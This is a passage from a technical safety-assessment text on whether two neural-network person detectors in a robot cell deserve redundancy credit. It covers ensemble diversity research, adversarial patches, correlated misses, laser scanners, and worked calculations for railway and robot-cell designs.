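*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which rewards networks for disagreeing about the wrong answers. Shown a cat, all the networks should answer "cat", but one might rank "dog" second and another "frog". *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) introduced GAL, which trains the networks so that their gradients point in different directions. A pattern crafted against one network should then do less damage to another, because the damage depends on the cosine of the angle between their gradients.

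*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) targets the fragile features directly. Given a photograph of a ship and one of a dog, the training software alters the ship's pixels slightly until network A's internal features resemble those it has for the dog, although a person would still see a ship. It then trains network B to label the altered picture as a ship. B learns not to rely on the features that misled A, and the networks take turns in both roles. This needs about as much computation as adversarial training.

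In groups of three small networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, only 3–6% of the attacks that defeated one DVERGE network also defeated another, compared with 60–70% for ADP and more than 80% between two of the three GAL networks.

*TRS* (2021) aimed to separate the gradients and also to make each network's output change more smoothly as the image changes. The paper compared all four methods, and the table shows the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that each group still classified correctly when an attack could change every colour value by up to 2% of its range.

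| Method | Correct under a simple one-step attack | Correct under a stronger attack of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 2.5% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 13.0% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 15.8% |

ADP comes second in one column and last in the other. An assessor who gets only the first column from a maker would misjudge all four methods.

Later attacks confirmed the weakness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) designed attacks for particular defences and concluded that ADP was not robust. It also attacked another group of networks that had each learned a different task to increase diversity. The group's developers had reported 57% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced this to less than 5%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) examined ADP, DVERGE and TRS networks and found that none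 was robust by itself. When the group picked one network at random for each image, a new attack was much more effective against DVERGE and TRS than a standard one.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE offers little protection against an attacker with full access to the networks. It gives the networks different weaknesses but does not remove them. In the robot cell, DVERGE might greatly reduce how often both detectors miss a person wearing a shirt crafted against detector A alone, but it would help much less against a shirt crafted against both.

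*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found a conflict between two goals of TRS. Limiting how strongly each network's output could react to a small change in the image made each network more robust, but attacks then transferred better between them, which reduced the benefit for the group. The paper also introduces a training method that lowers the transfer rate again and improves resistance to ordinary noise. *CEAR* (2026) combined diversity training with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the group's answer. This guarantee helps against faint disturbances across an image, but a bold print covering a worker's chest is a much larger change.

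Wu and colleagues provide the most relevant recent evidence, because they tested object detectors and included patches on people. Different weights alone had helped little, so they also shuffled the pixels within each four-by-four block of the image, using a different order for each of the ten variants. Each variant was trained on images shuffled in its own order. With both kinds of diversity, the stop sign patch succeeded in 20% of images instead of 73%. For two patches on people, the complete system reduced the success rate from 69% to 17% for one and from 59% to 9% for the other.

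The researchers also let the attacker know everything except the random numbers that the system draws for each frame. The attack's success rate on stop signs then rose to at most 26%. They did not repeat this test with people. The robot cell's two detectors have fixed weights, so an attacker with copies of both would face no such uncertainty.

Running ten variants also cut the frame rate from 67 to 5.4 frames per second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. At that rate, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 30 centimetres between frames. A faster mode runs the variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, so it does not help a worker whom the detector has never found.

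This approach can strengthen one channel, but ten variants that use the same camera and computer are still one channel. These methods are also designed to resist crafted inputs, and their results don't show whether they would make a worker crouching in a dark corner any safer.

### Moving the second camera

A second viewpoint helps most when an object hides the person from the first. Suppose that camera A hangs three metres above the floor and six metres from a stack of pallets 1.2 metres high. A worker crouches half a metre behind the stack. The lowest line of sight from the camera over the stack reaches the worker at a height of

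1.2 − (3 − 1.2) × 0.5 ÷ 6 = 1.05 metres

If the worker's head is 0.9 metres above the floor, no image from this camera shows any part of the worker, so no amount of training will help the detector find them. A second camera next to the first has almost the same blind spot, but one on the opposite wall has a clear view.

The limited published evidence is consistent with this geometry. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, a second camera only 30 centimetres away prevented about a fifth of the errors. Huang and colleagues' printed patterns almost stopped working when viewed from some directions behind the wearer. Neither study tested two cameras on opposite walls of a robot cell, so the maker has to measure c for that arrangement.

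Mounting the cameras on opposite walls can also leave areas that only one camera covers. If a cabinet hides a corner from camera B, the cell has a single channel in that corner, even if the block diagram shows two. The assessor should ask for a floor plan that marks how much of a standing, a crouching and a lying person each camera can see when the pallets are stacked as high as they get in production.

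Darkness and gaps in the training images affect both detectors wherever the cameras are mounted. A new viewpoint may even create a gap if detector B was trained on few images of people from that angle. Moving the camera therefore also requires better lamps and new training images taken from the actual position.

### Adding another type of sensor

A thermal camera records heat, and a lidar measures distance with its own light. Neither needs room lighting or records a shirt's printed colours the way an ordinary camera does. If the second channel uses either sensor, a dark corner or a colourful pattern is much less likely to defeat both detectors.

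Each new sensor has its own hard inputs. A person stands out less in a thermal image when the surroundings are near skin temperature, as they may be near an oven. A lidar receives few points from a small or distant body part. If these scenes differ from the ones that are hard for the camera, the pair benefits from the lower covariance that Littlewood and Miller described.

A second detector with a different sensor still has to learn what a person looks like. If both training sets lack people lying on the floor, both detectors may miss someone who has collapsed. A pallet can also hide a worker from both sensors. In the traffic recordings of Cao, Jaber and colleagues, camera and lidar misses were correlated even within ten metres, although less strongly than at longer distances. Teams also have fewer labelled thermal and lidar images to choose from, which may make the second detector less accurate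 and increase the chance that both teams use the same public dataset.

Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis that camera, lidar and radar are independent. That assumption would be a poor basis for redundancy credit, because the physical differences between the sensors explain why c might be low but don't show how low it is.

A single object can also defeat two types of sensor at once. In 2023, Xingxing Wei and colleagues reported a physical patch that hid people from both visible-light and infrared detectors, with success rates of 73% against YOLOv3 and 69% against Faster R-CNN. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for objects designed to go undetected by driving systems that combine camera and lidar. They also 3D-printed such objects and recorded them with real sensors. The lidar result concerns obstacles on a road, not people in a factory. Neither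 study shows how often a pattern crafted only against the camera would also defeat the other sensor.

### Using a channel without a learned component

A safety laser scanner sends short pulses of light in a flat fan and measures how long each takes to return. If the measured distance lies inside a zone that an engineer has drawn, the scanner switches off its output and the robot stops. The scanner does not classify objects, so it cannot miss a person by misclassifying them. A crouching worker, a worker in a patterned shirt and a cardboard box all stop the robot if they are in the scanning plane.

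The scanner's blind spots are mostly geometric. A scanner near the floor detects legs but not an arm that reaches into the zone at chest height, and it cannot detect anyone behind a pallet. These gaps stay the same until someone changes the layout. An engineer can find them with a drawing and a test rod, but nobody can map what a neural network will miss.

A light curtain is simpler still, but it detects people only as they pass through its beams, not once they are standing inside. A typical installation therefore keeps the robot stopped until someone outside has checked the cell and pressed a reset button. Radar presence sensors detect movement and can work through dust or smoke that would degrade a camera's image. They are worse at detecting a person who keeps still, metal objects can shield part of the zone, and a moving conveyor can cause false stops.

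Safety-rated products on the market mostly rely on measurements of this kind. SICK, a German sensor manufacturer, rates its deTec4 light curtain PL e and its nanoScan3 laser scanner PL d. The Italian company Inxpect has a radar system rated PL d. SICK's safeVisionary2, a 3D camera rated PL c, measures the travel time of light and checks whether something is inside a defined zone. All four are rated for detecting an object, an interruption or a movement, and no neural network has to decide whether it is a person.

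Some suppliers combine such a measurement with learned person detection, for example to let the robot continue when a pallet enters the zone but stop it for a worker. The assessor should then check the certificate to see which function is rated. If only the distance measurement is rated, the rating cannot be relied on to protect people when the network can overrule the measurement. It still holds if the network can only add stops, since the network is then an extra precaution.

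In the robot cell, a scanner that covers the whole zone at PL d would perform the safety function by itself. The camera would then be useful for what the scanner cannot detect, such as an arm reaching over the scanning plane. But the scanner also misses every such arm that the camera misses, so c is 100% and the cell has only one working channel. A camera and a scanner therefore count as two channels only for people whom both can detect. The assessor should assess each task separately, because a single value of c for the whole cell would hide this difference between tasks.

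A pair of this kind fits the ISO 13849-1 checklist's idea of diversity much better than two networks do, but some common causes of failure remain. One engineer may draw both protected zones too small, or both channels may end at the same contactor. Steam may blind both optical sensors, although a scanner will often detect the steam as an object and stop the robot.

### What comparing the channels can reveal

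Many two-channel systems compare their channels' outputs to find faults, and the maker may claim diagnostic coverage for comparing the two detectors in this way. In the earlier two-by-two table, detector A missed 100 people in 10,000 approaches and detector B missed 60. Both detectors missed 40 of the same people, and comparing their outputs would not reveal those misses because the outputs agree.

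| What happened | Number | Outputs | Does the robot stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A missed the person | 60 | Differ | Yes, because of B |
| Only B missed the person | 20 | Differ | Yes, because of A |
| Both missed the person | 40 | Agree | No |
| Both detected the person | 9,880 | Agree | Yes |

The comparison reveals 60 of A's 100 misses, and ISO 13849-1 classes a diagnostic coverage of 60% as low but sufficient for Category 3. But those 60 misses were already harmless because the second channel detected the person. The comparison reveals none of the 40 dangerous misses, which both channels share, so its diagnostic coverage for joint misses is zero, however often it runs. Similarly, the common-cause term in the PFH formula contains no reduction for diagnostic coverage.

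Disagreements are still worth recording. If B begins to miss people whom A detects, B's lens may be dirty or its latest update may have made it worse. The recordings also show which scenes are hard for one detector, and those scenes are good places to look for joint misses.

Someone has to review the recordings, because a disagreement can also mean that one detector has reported a person who isn't there. At the rate of single misses in the table (80 in total), a shift with 20 entries would produce one about every six shifts. If each detector also raises two false alarms per shift and none of them coincide, only about one disagreement in 26 is a real miss. Switching off the cell at every disagreement until a technician had checked it would soon frustrate everybody, because most of the stops would be unnecessary.

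A light curtain or a gate switch can reveal when both detectors miss a person, because it registers that someone has entered. If neither detector reports a person within the next second, the control system can stop the robot and save the recording. This coverage is credited to the additional device, which could have stopped the robot on its own, and not to the two detectors.

### The price of stopping for either detector

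Either detector must be able to stop the robot alone, or the cell does not have two channels. The price is that false alarms from both detectors stop it too:

False stops = A's false alarms + B's false alarms − those that coincide

Suppose each detector raises two false alarms per eight-hour shift. This is already demanding, because at 20 frames per second each detector may wrongly stop the robot only once in 288,000 frames. The pair causes three false stops per shift if half of A's false alarms coincide with B's, and four if none do. At three minutes per restart, four stops take 12 minutes, or 2.5% of the shift, compared with six minutes for a single detector.

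More diverse detectors may cause more false stops because their false alarms are less likely to coincide. Two similar networks may both mistake the same jacket on a chair for a person, which causes one stop. A camera and a radar sensor are more likely to raise false alarms for different reasons, such as a jacket for the camera and a fan for the radar.

The factory may refuse to accept more stops than before. To stay at two stops per shift, the engineers would have to raise both thresholds until each detector gives half as many false alarms. Suppose this increases each detector's miss rate from one person in 1,000 to one in 700. If c is still one half, the pair misses one person in 1,400. Compared with a single detector at its original threshold, the second camera has reduced misses by a factor of 1.4, not 2. The assessor should therefore measure c and the miss rates at thresholds the factory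 will accept.

Wu and colleagues faced the same problem with their ten variants. Keeping every box that any variant reported gave the best protection, but mAP on ordinary images fell from 56% to 42%, partly because false detections accumulated. They raised it back to 54% with a rule that keeps a low-scoring box only if the variants disagree strongly about it, because attacks tended to cause disagreement and ordinary false alarms did not. The rule also keeps what the original detector reports.

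In a robot cell, such a rule could discard a box around a real worker. If the original detector misses a crouching worker but all ten variants give the worker a score of 0.43, their agreement makes the box look like an ordinary false alarm. The maker would have to test the complete rule on hard scenes, because testing the networks individually would not reveal this error.

If the robot stopped only when both detectors reported a person, it would avoid most false alarms but fail to stop for more people than it would with one detector. With a miss rate of one in 1,000 for each detector and a c of one half, it would fail to stop for one person in 667.

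Werling and colleagues use a two-out-of-three vote in their braking example so that one wrong sensor can neither cause a false reaction nor prevent a necessary one. If three detectors each missed one person in 1,000 independently, two or more would miss the same person about three times in a million. But if each pair shared half of its misses, the vote would fail for between one person in 2,000 and one in 667, depending on how often all three missed together. At best, this equals the miss rate of a pair in which either detector can stop the robot, so adding a third detector with the same weaknesses may reduce false stops but doesn't make people safer.

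### Guidance on redundancy with learned components

Two documents from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) deal directly with AI in safety functions. The first, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), describes methods and risks but sets no requirements because it is a technical report. A maker can use it to explain a design but cannot claim redundancy credit by complying with it.

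The report covers redundancy, groups of networks and diversity in one short subclause, as one of several possible architectures. Another is a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. In the robot cell, a laser scanner that can stop the robot regardless of the network's output would play a similar role. The report's scope also includes non-AI functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

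Ladkin, a safety engineer at the German firm Causalis, criticises how TR 5469 describes the structure and behaviour of AI subsystems. He considers it an open question how to verify and validate such subsystems for safety-critical use. This matters for redundancy because a second detector is hard to assess if nobody can establish what the first one does reliably.

The second document, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for processes, techniques and architectures, and engineers are to use it with the functional safety standard that applies to their product, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 contains examples. The Serbian standards catalogue lists this part,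 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so an assessor should not treat its examples as settled practice.

BSI says the project began because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. Meanwhile, researchers have proposed their own criteria. In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) argue that redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with functional safety requirements.

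*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) calls for three or more redundant components on sufficiently independent hardware or software elements, each able to detect its own faults and switch to a safe state. The components should either use different kinds of input or differ in model, training data and development team.

The maker's two detectors come from different teams, but the pair would not meet this proposal. It has two components instead of three, both use ordinary camera images, and the teams may have used the same training data. Neither detector can recognise its own misses. The proposal reflects its authors' judgement and gives no failure rate, so a design that met every point would still need a measured c.

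## Two assessments worked through

The maker of the robot cell would like to multiply the miss rates of its two detectors and claim the result as their combined miss rate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) did this for freight trains with no staff on board in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They concluded that cameras alone could make such trains safe enough to certify if each train has enough redundant detectors.

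### Obstacle detection on a freight train

The trains travel at up to 120 km/h on ordinary open tracks, where a car might be standing on a level crossing. The hazard is that "no obstacle" is reported when there is one. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to the second-highest of four safety integrity levels. The railway standards do not yet give a figure for driverless trains, but the researchers expected future editions to be no stricter.

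The paper's basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel analyses the image with conventional software and the other with a neural network. The paper also allows two differently trained networks, as in the robot cell. A voter combines the channels' results. It reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and an error if the channels disagree for long. Hardware faults in the cameras and the voter hardly affected the assessment's result, which depends mainly on how often both channels miss the same obstacle.

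Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published error rates had suggested to them that neither kind of channel could yet get below 2%. If the misses are independent, a module misses

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

or one obstacle in 625. They also assumed that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. One module would then fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over a thousand times the tolerable rate. Two modules would still fail twice as often as allowed. The design therefore uses three, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. A collision requires all six channels to miss the obstacle:

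2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is nearly 300 times better than the target. The paper misstates the rate for one module as 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, when 2/24 × 0.0016 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error doesn't affect the calculation for three modules, which uses the correct factors, and it is a much smaller problem than the assumption of independence.

### Testing which pixels each channel used

Gleirscher and colleagues proposed a test for independence between the two channels, based on a published method that finds the pixels a detector needed to reach its answer. Both channels process the same series of images, and for each image the method produces one map per channel marking those pixels. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two series of maps are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues treat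 the channels' misses as independent and multiply their probabilities.

That last step does not follow, because a map shows only which pixels a channel relied on, and that alone does not determine whether the channel misses the obstacle. Suppose one channel recognises people by their heads and the other by their legs. Their maps would overlap little, but both could miss a person in dark clothes at dusk, when neither the head nor the legs stand out from the background. Two channels could also rely on the same pixels and still miss different people, because they process those pixels differently.

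The test also has difficulty with channels that work well. If both correctly find an obstacle, both maps should mark its location. Given 100 images, half with a car on the left and half with a car on the right, two perfect channels would both mark the left side in 50 images and the right side in the other 50. A chi-squared test comparing the sides would give a statistic of 100, far above the usual limit of 3.84, and reject independence. The developers would then have to retrain a network that had made no mistakes. A network that responded to the background instead of the car might pass more easily.

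Passing the chi-squared test would not prove independence, because no chi-squared test can. The paper reports no test on an actual pair of channels. An assessor who wants to know whether misses coincide should count joint misses directly, since both channels have to process the same images anyway.

Bad weather affects all the cameras at once, and Gleirscher and colleagues name it as the one common cause that the design cannot avoid. They expect at least one channel to detect it, because dense fog produces a series of images without recognisable shapes, and snow produces something like random noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. This is reasonable for dense fog, but light mist may hide a person 200 metres ahead but leave the rails visible. No camera would report a fault, and the images would be harder for all six channels to analyse.

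### The railway result with correlated misses

Gottschalk and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.58 and 0.65 between small networks trained on separate images. With a correlation of 0.6, the probability that both channels in a module miss the same obstacle becomes

0.04² + 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0246

The module now misses about one obstacle in 41, compared with one in 25 for a single channel. If the three modules are still independent of each other, the complete system fails 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, 12 times the tolerable rate.

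The modules are unlikely to be independent if the channels inside them are not. Gleirscher and colleagues describe the modules as independent because they are trained differently and use different recognition software, but the channels within a module also differ in training and software. All six cameras also point along the same track in the same light.

Estimating how often all six channels miss requires a model of how difficulty varies between scenes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, discusses two models for redundant sensors. The binomial model assumes independent errors. The beta-binomial model applies Eckhardt and Lee's idea, using a beta distribution to describe how difficulty varies.

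With a miss probability of 4% and a correlation of 0.6 between any two channels, the beta-binomial model gives

0.04 × 0.616 × 0.76 × 0.825 × 0.863 × 0.887 = 0.012

Each factor is the probability that a channel misses an obstacle, given that all the previous channels missed it. The first channel misses 4% of obstacles, and the second misses 62% of those. The rate rises to 89% by the sixth channel, because an obstacle that five channels have missed is almost certainly very hard to detect. The last three channels together reduce the misses by only about a third.

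| Assumption | One module misses | All three modules miss | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 0.0016 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Correlation of 0.6 within each module, modules independent | 0.025 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Correlation of 0.6 between any two channels | 0.025 | 0.012 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

A train running continuously would miss an obstacle about once in 330,000 years at the rate in the first row, and about once in six weeks at the rate in the last.

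The value of 0.6 may well be too high for this design. It comes from toy classifiers, whereas one channel in the railway module uses conventional software instead of a neural network. That software may have trouble with different scenes than the neural network does, which would lower the correlation. A value of 0.6 would be a fairer guess for the paper's alternative of two neural networks. The 4% may also be too pessimistic. The model treats each obstacle as a single request to the detector, but a train takes many pictures of an obstacle as it approaches, and the detector may find it in a later picture after missing it in the first.

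If the modules were independent of each other, the railway design could meet the target with a correlation of up to about 0.23 within each module. If all six channels were equally correlated, the limit under the beta-binomial model would be only about 0.03. In the traffic recordings of Cao, Jaber and colleagues, even a camera detector and a lidar detector had a correlation of 0.16 at short range. The railway design may still be safe enough, but nobody can tell without measuring the correlation.

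### What the follow-up changed

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues published a longer technical report on the same design, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, in December 2023. They corrected the rate for one module to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour but kept the pixel test and the final figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Most of the new work concerns the miss probability of a single network. The method divides all possible images into classes that the network treats alike, then draws test images until every known class has appeared. After enough draws, any unknown class would probably have appeared too. For example, if an overlooked class made up one in 1,000 obstacle images, about 3,000 independent images would have a 95% chance of including it.

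Peleska and colleagues had tried their technique for finding the classes only on handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. If it works on real obstacles, it could better support the 4% figure, but it would not measure how often two channels miss the same obstacle.

Both publications point out that EN 50129, the railway standard for electronic safety systems, accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore relied on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, to justify counting the errors of a trained network. Because they did not claim redundancy credit under the conventional railway standard, their result is not a precedent for claiming it under a conventional machinery standard.

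### The robot cell with two networks

The following assumptions are deliberately generous to the maker. People approach the robot five times per hour around the clock, and each detector misses one person in 10,000, a tenth of the miss rate in most of the earlier examples. One detector alone would then miss someone 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or about once in 12 weeks.

The rate of joint misses is this figure multiplied by the conditional miss share, c. The table compares the results with the performance level bands. The bands are only a point of comparison, since the PFH leaves out such misses.

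| c | Basis for this value | Joint misses per hour | One joint miss in | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Independent misses | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,280 years | PL e |
| 2% | The share ISO 13849-1 assumes for hardware | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | PL a |
| 16% | Camera and lidar correlation at short range | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 17 months | PL a |
| 50% | Each detector misses half of what the other misses | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 24 weeks | None |
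| 100% | The second detector adds nothing | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 weeks | None |

The first row is the maker's calculation, which would support the highest performance level. The second row applies the standard's hardware assumption to the networks, and the result falls just inside the lowest level. With a common-cause factor of 50%, the pair falls outside the bands for all performance levels.

Half of each detector's misses could coincide with the other's without anything unusual happening. Suppose one approach in 5,000 is so hard that each detector has an even chance of missing the person, and both detectors find everyone else. Each then misses one person in 10,000, and c is 50%. At five approaches per hour, such a scene occurs about once every six weeks, so a month of test recordings could easily not include one.

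To stay within PL d, the pair needs fewer than 10⁻⁶ joint misses per hour:

c < 10⁻⁶ ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.2%

An assessor might reasonably require the combined rate of hardware failures and joint misses to stay below the limit. The earlier pair of 33-year channels had a PFH of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That would leave 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for joint misses and lower the limit on c to about 0.15%.

Showing with 95% confidence that c is below 0.2% requires 1,497 independent misses by one detector, none shared by the other. At one miss per 10,000 approaches, that means recording about 15 million approaches. One cell would need 342 years, and 100 identical cells would need about 3.4 years. Measuring joint misses directly would also take about 15 million approaches.

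Staging hard scenes produces misses much faster, but it cannot support this claim. Suppose volunteers crouch in a corner where each detector misses 20% of them. Even if the two detectors' misses in that corner were independent, B would miss 20% of the people A missed. Any scene hard enough to produce many misses quickly will therefore produce a c far above 0.2%.

Staged tests can still bound the contribution of a known scene. If people crouch in that corner in one approach out of 10,000, the pair can miss up to one in 500 of those crouching approaches before that scene alone reaches the PL d limit. About 1,500 staged approaches without a joint miss would support a miss rate that low. Volunteers could complete these in three weeks at 100 a day. The other 9,999 out of 10,000 approaches would still need their own evidence and may include hard scenes nobody has thought of.

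Evidence against the pair is much easier to collect. Suppose the maker pools the recordings of ten identical cells over five and a half months, giving 200,000 approaches. Detector A missed 20 people, and B also missed eight of them. The estimate for c is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%, and the pair misses someone about 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Even if c is at the lower end of the interval, that rate is almost 100 times too high for PL d.

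The maker could try to improve the detectors instead of reducing their overlap. With a c of 50%, each detector would have to miss no more than one person in 2.5 million. A detector used alone would have to miss no more than one in five million to meet the same limit.

### The same cell with a laser scanner

Now suppose the maker replaces detector B with a safety laser scanner rated PL d, mounted near the floor. The limit for joint misses stays the same, so the scanner may miss at most one in 500 of the people the camera misses. The evidence changes, though, because the scanner's blind spots are mostly geometric and an engineer can check them without waiting for the camera to miss 1,497 people.

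The gaps need care, because a rare one can cancel the whole benefit. Assume that in one approach out of 100, or 0.05 times per hour, only an arm enters the zone, above the scanning plane. If the camera misses one arm in 100, which would be a good result for such a small target, the pair misses

0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ arms per hour

This is the same as the rate for a single camera and whole people in the two-network design. The solution is either a transparent panel along the edge of the zone or another scanner at chest height.

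Muting can create a similar gap. Many cells let pallets through by briefly ignoring the scanner's stop signal. If 5% of approaches happen while the scanner is muted, only the camera covers them, and it misses 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ people per hour, which is in the band for PL a. The real figure would probably be higher, because a large pallet passing through may hide the person from the camera.

Before giving any credit, the assessor should therefore ask for the following:

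| What the maker has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone who can get within the robot's reach first enters the scanning plane | Floor plan, and trials with a test rod behind every machine and pallet position |
| Nobody can reach over, climb over or crawl under the plane | Measured heights and distances, fixed panels |
| The robot stops in time | Measured delay from the scanner to standstill, with the robot at full speed and load |
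| The scanner detects real clothing at its longest range | Trials with the darkest overalls and boots used on site |
| People cannot enter while the scanner is muted | Muting sequence, and attempts to walk in beside a pallet |
| The network cannot cancel a stop from the scanner | Wiring diagram and fault tests |
| No single shared part disables both channels | Separate power supplies and contactors, with tests of each |

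If the maker can show all of this, the scanner alone performs the safety function at PL d. The assessor does not need to multiply anything by the camera's miss rate or estimate c.

The camera still adds some protection because it can detect people when the scanner has failed. If the scanner fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour and someone tests it once a day, a failure remains undiscovered for 12 hours on average. About 60 people approach in that time, and the camera misses an average of 0.006 people. The pair would therefore miss someone because of a broken scanner about 3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Multiplying the scanner's failure rate by the camera's expected misses is defensible here because a failed circuit in the scanner has no obvious connection with a person's posture or the light. This figure alone would not justify PL e, which also requires evidence on the camera channel, its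 software and the remaining gaps in coverage.

### The assessor's record

An assessor should write the reasoning down so that another person can check it. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe a useful method from safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains. The project team started from a list of known safety concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels or poor robustness. They broke each concern down into verifiable requirements, set thresholds where possible, and attached the evidence. Choosing a threshold often took expert judgement. The method requires an independent assessment before operation and continued monitoring afterwards.

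The project could not show that it had dealt with every concern. Zeller and Schnitzer report that unreliability in corner cases remained unresolved, partly because a developer must first find the unusual situations in which a detector might fail. The robot cell's list of hard scenes has the same problem. Slides from safe.trAIn (2025) include the question "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" about machine-learning metrics. An assessor can ask this about every document the maker supplies. For example, an accuracy of 99.99% for each detector is evidence of how often each one misses a person, but not of how often both miss the same person at once.

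The record below applies this approach to the robot cell. It uses the invented results from the examples, including the earlier transfer test, and assumes the scanner passed the checks above.

| Claim | Evidence | Shared causes left open | Credit granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one random hardware failure, the other detector can still stop the robot | Wiring diagrams, fault tests, at least 75 checklist points, PFH of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Shared maintenance staff and simultaneous software updates | Hardware calculation accepted within PL d |
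| The two networks jointly miss fewer than one person in a million hours | Eight joint misses among A's 20 misses; estimated rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | Crouching, poor light, public training images, backbone of unknown origin | None; PL d refused for the two-network design |
| The two networks stop the robot for a person in a crafted pattern | Both missed the wearer in 59% of approaches with the tested pattern | All patterns not yet tested | None; no hourly rate assigned |
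| With the scanner installed, everyone who can reach the robot triggers a stop | Floor plan, rod and clothing trials, panels, muting tests, PL d certificate | Pallets stacked outside their marked places, one engineer responsible for both zones | PL d on the scanner's rating; no further credit for the camera |

Although detector B gets no credit in the second row, it reduced the number of missed people from 20 to eight, and the maker can report that as a measured improvement. The record should give the date, software versions, thresholds and layout for each row. If the network or a lamp is changed, the rows about the detectors need to be reassessed. If a machine or a panel is moved, the row about the scanner needs to be reassessed as well.
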